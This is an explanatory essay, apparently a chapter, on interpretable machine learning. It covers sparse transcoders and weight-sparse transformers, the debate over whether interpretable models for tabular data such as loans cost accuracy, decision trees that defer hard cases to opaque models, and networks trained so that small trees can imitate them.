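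In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with those of the original MLPs. The similarity was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that the Jacobians are proportional. Almost all of it came from what the researchers call neuron features, which closely copy the input and output weights of a single neuron in the original MLP. The similarity was still about 0.3 with only these features, and fell to about 0.05 with only the others.

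Neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but were active far more often than the rest. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58 percent of feature activity in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest. They were also more stable across training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of these were neuron features. Many of the unmatched features may result from the random starting point, although some that look different could still carry overlapping information.

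These results raise the question of whether the stand-in is needed. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that keeping only the most active neurons gave a worse replacement than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they trained one linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output. With this correction, the pruned MLP matched the original model's token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the original MLP's output less accurately. Arora, Wu and colleagues also report, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

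Transcoders still detect some things that neurons miss. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 76 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. It is unclear whether the model uses such features or whether they only help the transcoder with reconstruction. The low scores are based on the Jacobian, which covers only small changes, so it is also unclear how these features would perform under larger interventions.

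### Training a language model to be readable

Another approach is to train a language model whose parts are easy to read. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

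Gao and colleagues used circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value, then counted the circuit's connections. When the models were equally good at predicting code overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

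One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The two neurons and the attention channels involved have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think a researcher could have understood the circuit without knowing the task.

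Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. They also caused an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

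Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out the method for the most capable models. A follow-up post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

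Later work has both supported and questioned these results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main findings of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the pruned circuits' computations differ from those of the full models.

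The sparse model is the real model, but the pruned circuit is a stand-in for it and may work differently. The search rewards any small set of parts that performs the task while the rest stays fixed, even if the full network performs the task another way. Gao and colleagues found that deleting the circuits badly damaged performance, which shows that the model needs those parts but not that it uses them as described. They say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

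There is some evidence that findings from sparse models carry over to dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as expected from the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and passed the change over the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

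Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary. They suggest that, to save computing power, a sparse model bridged to a much larger dense one could be limited to a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception. A search for deception would face the same difficulty as in the XOR example, because the dense model could have a circuit that the sparse one never had to learn.

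## Does choosing an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Readable language models like those of Gao and colleagues need far more computing power than ordinary ones. A lender has a much easier problem, because its data is a table with one row per applicant and columns such as debt and income. Some researchers think that for data like this, an interpretable model is often as accurate as an opaque one.

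### Rudin's claim and its exceptions

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table whose columns a person can understand. She argues that neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list once such data is well prepared. She makes an exception for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound files and the choice of algorithm matters more.

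One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial score, which needs more than 130 inputs. But COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published the formula. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how the rules would perform against the best opaque model.

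A 2018 competition run by FICO is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to predict credit defaults with an opaque model and then explain the model. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on these data.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the claim in terms of noise. A problem is noisy if the inputs do not determine the answer. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin counts vision and language as non-noisy, and says that complex networks have made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Language fits this division badly, because the start of a sentence rarely determines the next word, yet large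 networks predict it much better than simple models do. The amount of data and the form of the inputs probably also matter.

The 2025 paper is a reply to Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests and who argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex models. Rudin thinks Breiman was comparing opaque models with linear models and greedily built trees. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and trees that software has optimised as a whole. A linear model must change a defendant's predicted risk score by the same amount for each year of age, whereas an additive model can let the score fall steeply during a person's twenties and then level off. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which models count as interpretable.

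### Why many good models make a simple one likely

In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman borrowed the name for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use this effect to argue that accurate simple models often exist. For a class of models $F$, they define the Rashomon set as

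$$R(F, \theta) = \{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

where $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error. If the best model is wrong on 20 percent of cases and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of $F$ that belongs to the set. In these terms, as *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) puts it, a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

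The simplest version of the argument uses random sampling. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good, meaning their error on the whole population is within $\gamma$ of the best. If we choose 526 models at random and call them simple, the chance that none is good is about $0.99^{526}$, or half a percent. A similar guarantee would take 5,156 simple models if only 100 of the 100,000 were good, but only 104 if 5,000 were good.

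If at least one simple model is good, a lender can search the simple models alone. With probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the best of them has a training error of at most

$$L(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $L(f_2^*)$ is the lowest population error in the full class and $n$ is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the last term is 1.6 percentage points.

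Nobody picks simple models at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this setup artificial. Their more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance $\delta$, and that nearby models have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains at least one simple model, which is accurate because every model in the Rashomon set is accurate.

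Whether simple models lie that close depends on what "simple" means. Any function with values between 0 and 1 can be matched to within 0.05 by one that takes only ten values. But that function can take each value on a region of any shape, while the regions of an ordinary decision tree are boxes. That is why a tree needed 50 leaves to follow a diagonal line with 1 percent disagreement.

Having many accurate models does not guarantee that any of them is simple. For example, the lamp with twenty switches is on when an odd number of them are up. Changing the lamp's state in up to 1 percent of the million or so switch settings gives an astronomical number of functions. All are at least 99 percent accurate, but each needs over a million leaves as a decision tree. These functions are a tiny fraction of all possible functions of twenty switches, so the Rashomon ratio is small even though the set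 of accurate models is huge.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. They suggest running several kinds of algorithm as an indirect test. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is probably worth looking for a simple model in it.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), saw this pattern over twenty years ago. In a comment on Breiman's paper, Hoadley reported that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data, and Rudin quotes this comment. His interpretable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin now calls it the norm.

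### How noise favours simple models

Semenova and Rudin later looked for a reason why large Rashomon ratios might be common. The explanation in Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, has four steps:

1. Noise in the recorded outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on their training data.
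3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best one, so the analyst may be able to find an even simpler model that is just as good.

An invented example illustrates the first three steps. Suppose that 60 percent of borrowers repay, regardless of their records. The best model approves everyone and is wrong for 40 percent of them. A lender instead fits a tree with 32 leaves to 352 past loans, with 11 loans in each leaf. In about a quarter of the leaves, most of the 11 borrowers defaulted by chance. The tree refuses everyone who reaches those leaves and is wrong for 60 percent of them. Its overall error is 45 percent, and testing on held-out loans would lead the lender towards a smaller tree.

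Now suppose that 95 percent of borrowers repay. Fewer than one leaf in 100,000 would contain a majority of defaulters, so the large tree would do no harm and the lender would have no reason to simplify it. When there is little noise, we can't conclude from this argument that a simple model will do as well, and if the true pattern is complicated, a simple model may do much worse.

The researchers found the expected pattern in real data. On four datasets, the depth that worked best on held-out data fell as they added noise. On 19 datasets, simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios. They cite estimates that between 8.0 and 38.5 percent of the labels in real datasets are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noise forces analysts to simplify even if a complex process generated the data.

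This last point can also count against simple models, because noise can hide a real difference in accuracy. If each recorded outcome has a probability $\rho$ of being flipped at random, the gap between two models' accuracies shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\rho$. With 38.5 percent noise, a gap of five percentage points looks like about one. If the noise comes from chance events, such as job losses, the better model can gain only that one point. But if it comes from clerical errors, which Semenova and colleagues think are part of the problem, the better model is still five points more accurate about what really happened. Two models that tie on a lender's badly recorded data may therefore not be equally good.

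### When a restriction helps and when it hurts

If a class of opaque models contains all the interpretable ones, its best member must be at least as accurate as the best interpretable model. An interpretable model can be more accurate than the opaque model we choose only because we have to estimate which opaque model is best from limited data.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability by treating it as a constraint on which models a learner may choose. Standard learning theory then separates two effects. Let $F_1$ be the interpretable class and $F_2$ the wider one, let $f_1^*$ and $f_2^*$ be the best models in each, and let $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$ be the models that someone actually fits to the data. If $L$ is the error on new cases, then

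$$L(\hat{f}_1) - L(\hat{f}_2) = \bigl[L(f_1^*) - L(f_2^*)\bigr] + \bigl[L(\hat{f}_1) - L(f_1^*)\bigr] - \bigl[L(\hat{f}_2) - L(f_2^*)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best model in the wider class, and it is never negative. The other two are estimation errors, which measure how far each fitted model falls short of the best in its class. Choosing an interpretable model loses no accuracy when the wider class's extra estimation error is at least as large as the first bracket.

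Suppose the best possible interpretable model is wrong on 12 percent of loans and the best possible opaque model on 10 percent. With 1,000 past loans to learn from, estimation error might add 1 percentage point to the interpretable model's error rate and 4 to the opaque model's. The interpretable model would then be more accurate, with an error rate of 13 percent against 14. With a million loans, estimation error might add almost nothing to the interpretable model's rate and 0.3 points to the opaque model's, so the opaque model would be more accurate, at 10.3 percent against about 12. A small lender and a large bank could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which kind of model is more accurate for them.

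The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect the first bracket to be small, and the noise argument gives a reason to expect the last one to be large, but neither shows this for a particular dataset. Software for opaque models can also limit estimation error, for example by stopping the training early, so a well-tuned opaque model may lose little accuracy even when data are scarce.

### Comparisons on real tables

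Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared opaque and interpretable models on two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

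Besides accuracy, the researchers measured precision among the quarter of cases with the highest scores, which is the share of students or houses in that quarter that were flagged correctly. They chose a quarter because they assumed that the school and the assessors could deal with only that many cases. In the table below, XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and the baseline is a dummy model for comparison.

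| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (opaque) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

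The best opaque model was about one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable one on both problems. Their precision was equal on the student problem, but XGBoost's was seven points higher on the housing problem. A lender who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference, which matters when inspections are limited. However, Bell and colleagues did not test optimised trees or additive models with curved effects, both of which Rudin recommends, so the seven points may overstate how much precision must be given up for interpretability. Selbæk and Hammer did test an additive model, and it ranked cases almost as well as their opaque models.

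The choice among interpretable models can matter more than the choice between interpretable and opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical targets and seven on 79 datasets with yes/no targets. It tuned each method separately for each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of 6. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot directly measure how much accuracy one loses by choosing an interpretable model.

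For numerical targets, the explainable boosting machine ranked first. It is an additive model that learns a curve for each feature with boosted trees and can include some interactions. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and linear models were near the bottom. Someone who tried only linear regression could easily conclude that choosing an interpretable model means losing a lot of accuracy. The top methods kept their places when the researchers changed the distribution of outcomes between training and testing, but decision trees dropped in the ranking.

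For yes/no targets, the boosting machine had only a slight lead, and most other methods overlapped in performance. The choice of method still matters, because the best one varied from one dataset to the next. No property of the data that Billa and colleagues measured reliably predicted which method would be best, so a lender would have to try several.

Billa and colleagues also found that trees from GOSDT, an optimising program, were much smaller than ordinary trees but slightly less accurate. This casts doubt on how much accuracy optimisation adds, though Rudin sees "a world of difference" between an optimised tree and one from CART, Breiman's greedy method. GOSDT was limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so it might do better with more time.

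Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off. None of the results above includes the newer neural networks, such as TabPFN, that are pretrained on many tables. If these networks clearly beat additive models on noisy data, that would count against Rudin's prediction that complex methods cannot do so.

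### Did people understand the interpretable models better?

Most accuracy comparisons assume that people can understand decision trees and linear models but not random forests. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations of its outputs. Everyone also saw a summary of how important each feature was to the model. They then predicted the model's output for a particular student or house and named the feature that mattered most overall.

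The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable and opaque models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Participants were worst at naming the most important feature when they saw a tree diagram, often because they picked the question at the top of the tree even though the summary showed that another feature mattered more.

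Bell and colleagues conclude that opaque models may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable. Their evidence is thin, because participants never saw XGBoost, the most accurate model. They saw random forests, which had the same precision as the best interpretable model in the survey (0.70 on the student data and 0.78 on the housing data). Each participant also spent only about ten minutes on the study, and some thought the question about the most important feature referred to a single case.

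The result still undermines the assumption that a tree diagram is enough to make people understand a model. But predicting an output is different from checking the reason for it. People might use a list of important features to guess correctly that a forest will refuse an applicant, and still have no way to find out why. Someone who has learned to read a tree diagram can trace exactly how the tree reached a refusal.

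### Computing time and expert labour

Even when an interpretable model is just as accurate, it can take more computation to build. GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree, and symbolic regression used all the time that Billa and colleagues allowed. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, notes that additive models can also take a lot of computation to train, and that additive models and symbolic regression both become hard to interpret when they include interactions or deeply nested formulas.

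The search for the best small model can also be quick. Rudin reports that the program CORELS found the best possible rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Another program takes a few minutes to build medical scores that add up small whole numbers of points, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to construct such a score by hand. A lender who fits a new model once a year would lose little even if fitting took a hundred times longer, several minutes instead of a few seconds.

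Expert labour is probably the larger cost. Someone has to decide what "interpretable" should mean for the problem and build features that people in the field recognise, and Rudin says many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

The work of building an interpretable model can also improve accuracy. Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. But engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting these led to much larger gains. The team's most accurate models were sparse. In other projects, an analyst could use a simple model to clean the data and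 then train an opaque model on the result, so such gains are not always a reason to deploy the simple model.

Companies that sell predictions have little incentive to develop interpretable models, because customers could copy a three-rule model for free. Rudin therefore suggests that organisations that introduce opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A stricter version would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under either rule, a lender would have to measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with an interpretable model before claiming that it needed an opaque one.

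## Models that are only partly interpretable

If a lender's readable tree is less accurate than an opaque model, the lender can use the tree for the applications it handles well and pass the rest to the opaque model, an arrangement known as deferral. Alternatively, the lender can use a neural network for every application but train it so that a small tree can imitate it closely.

### Which cases to defer

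Early versions of deferral used simple models other than trees. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) paired an opaque model with rules or with a linear model. Ferry (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, used rule lists and found that the pair could be as accurate as the opaque model alone, or even more accurate. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, extended the idea to decision trees. Each leaf of their trees either gives an output or hands the case to the opaque model. They look for the tree that minimises

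$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{share deferred} + \gamma \times \text{number of leaves}$$

The error is the share of all cases that get a wrong output, whichever model produces it. The penalty for each deferred case is $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, deferring ten cases is worthwhile only if it avoids more than one error.

Once the leaves are fixed, the lender can decide about each one separately. A leaf that $n$ past cases reach should defer if

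$$\text{opaque model's errors} + \lambda n < \text{errors of the leaf's best single output}$$

Suppose that 200 past borrowers reach a leaf, and 150 of them repaid. Approving everyone there makes 50 errors. Deferring to the opaque model makes 24, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per borrower. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the total for deferring is 24 + 20 = 44, which is less than 50, so the leaf defers. At $\lambda = 0.15$, the total is 24 + 30 = 54, so the leaf approves everyone. The two options are equal at $\lambda = 26/200 = 0.13$.

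Every applicant who reaches a leaf that does not defer gets that leaf's output, so the path through the tree completely explains the decision. By deferring, the tree also marks the cases it leaves unexplained, whereas a surrogate does not show which of its explanations are wrong.

Some lenders may prefer to cap the share of cases deferred, for example at 20 percent, instead of setting a penalty for each deferral. A cap allows some trade-offs that no single penalty can produce, and Schwartz and colleagues construct examples in which using a penalty instead of a cap adds almost 25 percentage points of error. On 13 real datasets, it added less than 0.3 points on average.

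### Why a simple algorithm does almost as well

Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to build the tree:

- CART-and-convert grows an ordinary tree with CART, the standard greedy method, and then applies the rule above to each leaf.
- PI-CART is also greedy, but it takes the option to defer into account when it chooses each question.
- PI-Branches searches for the best tree under the full objective.

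They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over all possible limits on deferral. Across 15 datasets, the methods' average scores ranged from 84.84 to 85.44 percent. The gaps were much larger on several small datasets, up to 10.9 points, but no method won consistently. The averages exclude the two largest datasets, on which PI-Branches ran out of memory, and three artificial puzzles that resemble parity, on which greedy methods are known to fail. On one of these puzzles, PI-Branches scored 72.5 percent and the converted trees scored between 51 and 55 percent.

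A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the small differences. It compares the trade-offs between error and deferral that different prices produce. Let $R$ be the error rate of CART's tree when it never defers, and $R^*$ the lowest error rate of any permitted tree that never defers. At any given share of deferred cases, the converted tree's error exceeds that of the best possible tree by at most

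$$R(1 - 2R^*) + \delta + \alpha$$

Here $\delta$ is the loss from choosing imperfectly which leaves defer, and $\alpha$ measures how unevenly the opaque model's mistakes fall across the inputs.

The argument is simplest when $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are zero. Every deferral then has the same loss $z$, which is the opaque model's error rate plus $\lambda$. The converted tree can keep its loss down to $R$ by never deferring, or to $z$ by always deferring. The best tree can do better by deferring only its worst leaves. But a leaf's majority output is wrong on at most half of its cases, so for $z$ up to one half, deferral cannot reduce a leaf's loss below $2z$ times its original value. The best tree's total loss is therefore at least $2zR^*$. The gap between the bounds for the two trees is largest when $z = R$, where it equals $R - 2RR^*$.

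If CART has found the best tree that never defers, the bound is highest at an error rate of 25 percent, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and it is 8 points at an error rate of 10 percent. The theorem therefore limits what a better algorithm could gain, but it does not explain why the gains on real data were close to zero.

The bound also becomes useless when the opaque model is much better on some inputs than on others, and the researchers built a dataset to show this. Each case has a hidden class, and the recorded label matches it 75 percent of the time. The tree can use twelve noisy copies of the hidden class and a yes/no feature unrelated to the label. The opaque model is always right when that feature is "yes" and guesses when it is "no".

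CART gains nothing by splitting on the extra feature, because the feature does not help predict the label. But a tree that ignores it cannot be more than 75 percent accurate on average, whether it predicts or defers. A tree that splits on it and defers the "yes" half could reach 87.5 percent. PI-CART and PI-Branches both clearly beat the converted trees on these data. Schwartz and colleagues have not yet found a real dataset with the same pattern, so a lender could reasonably start with CART and convert the result.

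### A tree that asks about named concepts

A photograph has no named features, such as income or debt, for a decision tree to split on. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to predict named concepts from the pixels, and a second model to predict the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept, and the model recalculates the grade.

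The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42 grades and an ordinary network's was 0.44. It did reduce accuracy on a harder task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent of the photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

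In many of these models the second step is also a neural network, so a person can read the concepts but not how the model combines them. For the bird task, Schwartz and colleagues replaced a second-step network of about 60,000 weights with a tree of depth 8, which can have up to 256 leaves, enough for all 200 species. The tree could pass photographs to a large network that predicts the species directly from the pixels. When the tree classified 57 percent of the photographs itself, the combination was as accurate as the original bottleneck model. This is a weaker result than matching the pixel network, since bottleneck models tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones.

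The explanations also start from the concepts and leave out how an opaque network estimates them. A path may include "black bill" for a bird whose bill is not black and still end at the right species. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, about 3 percent of the predicted bird concepts were wrong. If errors were independent and equally common for every concept, about one in five paths of eight questions would contain a mistake.

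In one pair of photographs, such a tree correctly identified the first bird as a green kingfisher. The answers to the first four questions were the same for the second bird, but it had a grey back, so it reached a leaf that defers to the pixel network, which correctly identified it as a belted kingfisher. A user can see why the tree deferred on the second bird, but not how the network identified the species.

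### The cases left without an explanation

Deferral may fail the people who most need an explanation. The lender owes every refused applicant reasons, but a model that nobody can read decides the deferred cases. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, raise this objection to their own starting point, a single tree that defers. Rudin, the critic of opaque models, is one of the authors. Their measurements show that the opaque model is also much less reliable on deferred cases than the tree is on the cases it keeps:

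| What the model predicts | Error where the tree answers (%) | Error on deferred cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| High demand for rental bikes | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| Customers who leave | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Risk on home-equity credit | 25.6 | 36.4 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS data) | 31.6 | 36.2 |

One reason is that the deferred cases really are harder. Heile and colleagues point out that an opaque model may also look better than it is on training data it has overfitted. The tree then defers to it there, and the advantage disappears on new cases.

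Under the rule for leaves, however, the tree may keep cases that are hard to predict. Suppose that half of the 200 borrowers at a leaf repaid, and the opaque model is wrong about 90 of them. Deferring would avoid only ten errors, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the tree keeps the leaf. Applicants there get a complete explanation of a decision that is no more accurate than a coin toss. The tree defers cases in which the opaque model seems to have found a pattern that the tree missed, and these are the cases in which the lender would learn something new from an explanation.

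Adding questions to the deferring leaves does not help if the tree is already the best one for the chosen penalties, because the extra leaves would add more to the total penalty than they removed. Heile and colleagues instead train a second tree for all the deferred cases together, so each new question counts only once. The second tree can defer to a third, and so on, until an opaque model handles the remaining cases. To limit overfitting, they train the later models on all the data, giving less weight to cases further from the deferred region.

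They compared the result with XGBoost, which also served as the fallback. On the phishing data, a single tree without deferral was 95.3 percent accurate and XGBoost was 97.3 percent accurate. The sequence of trees also reached 97.3 percent while deferring only 19 percent of cases to XGBoost. To come within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, the method had to defer up to about 40 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

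On the home-equity data, deferral barely improved accuracy. The single tree was 70.5 percent accurate, the sequence 70.6 percent and XGBoost 71.2 percent, and these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. The sequence still deferred about 6 percent of applicants to XGBoost, where each passed through roughly 900 yes/no splits spread over many trees, even after the researchers had compressed the model. For credit data like these, a lender would probably do better to use the single tree for everyone.

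Where deferral does improve accuracy, a lender can still reduce the harm to deferred applicants. The formula applies the same penalty to every deferred case, but the lender could set a higher one for leaves where the opaque model refuses many people, so that the tree decides more of those cases. It could also use a readable model as the fallback. Heile and colleagues tried this with a single tree in the last position, and on most datasets the sequence was clearly more accurate than one near-optimal tree. Or the lender could send deferred applications to a loan officer, who can at least ask the applicant for more information.

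### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

A surrogate fitted after training has to make do with whatever network the training produced. But networks with very different weights can be about equally accurate, and a small tree may match some of them much better than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced tree regularization, which steers training towards networks that are easy to imitate. If $W$ stands for the network's weights, training minimises

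$$\text{prediction loss}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

To compute $\Omega(W)$, the software runs the network on the training examples, fits a decision tree to its outputs, prunes the tree, and averages the number of questions each example passes through. In the invented loan tree, every applicant faces two questions, so the average path length is 2. A tree that decides 90 percent of applications after one question and the rest after six has an average path length of 1.5, although its depth is 6. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the number of nodes, which could penalise an accurate tree that needs long paths for a few unusual cases.

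The penalty does not fit gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, because it has no slope to follow. Gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the total, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves all the network's yes/no outputs as they were, so the fitted tree and $\Omega$ stay the same. When an output does flip, the tree may change suddenly.

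Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They save the first network's weights at many points during training, add some random sets of weights, and fit a tree for each set to find its true path length. The second network learns from these pairs. Its estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it in place of $\Omega$. Old examples become less relevant as the first network changes, so the researchers periodically retrain the second network on recent ones. On a speech task, retraining every 25 passes through the data added less than 4 percent to the training time.

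Tests of the method used records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, among other data. At average path lengths of 2 to 10 questions, the probability that the network ranked a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with standard penalties on the size of the weights. The networks also did better than ordinary decision trees with the same path length. This last comparison favors the networks, because accuracy is measured on the network itself but path length is measured on a tree that only approximates it. Across twelve prediction tasks, the trees' fidelity to the networks ranged from 81 to 93 percent.

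A sepsis specialist who read two of the trees found the one for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital rated some young patients without organ failure as high-risk and others with organ failure as low-risk, which led to hypotheses about factors missing from the records. But in-hospital death was the task with the lowest fidelity, so it would make sense to check whether the network makes the same odd predictions before looking for a cause in the data.

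### One tree for each region

A single small tree may be too simple to cover all patients. A strong penalty makes the network less accurate, and a weak one lets the tree grow too large to read. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a separate tree for each of several regions that experts define in advance, such as surgical and medical patients. A doctor then knows which tree applies to which patient.

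The sum of the regions' average path lengths is a poor penalty. Suppose three regions have average path lengths of 8, 7.5 and 2. Cutting the third from 2 to 0 lowers the sum as much as cutting the first from 8 to 6, so training may reduce the easy region to a constant output and leave the hard ones unreadable. Penalising only the region with the longest average path avoids this, but then two regions can alternate as the most complex, and training took about nine times as long.

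The researchers settled on a function called sparsemax, which divides the penalty among the few most complex regions. If three regions have path lengths of 8, 7.5 and 2, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Training was about as fast as with other penalties. On an artificial problem with five regions, the regional method reached 93.1 percent accuracy with an average path of 8.2 questions. A single global tree penalty gave 84.5 percent and 6.3 questions, and training without a penalty gave 83.0 percent and 17.9 questions.

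### Why perfect fidelity would defeat the purpose

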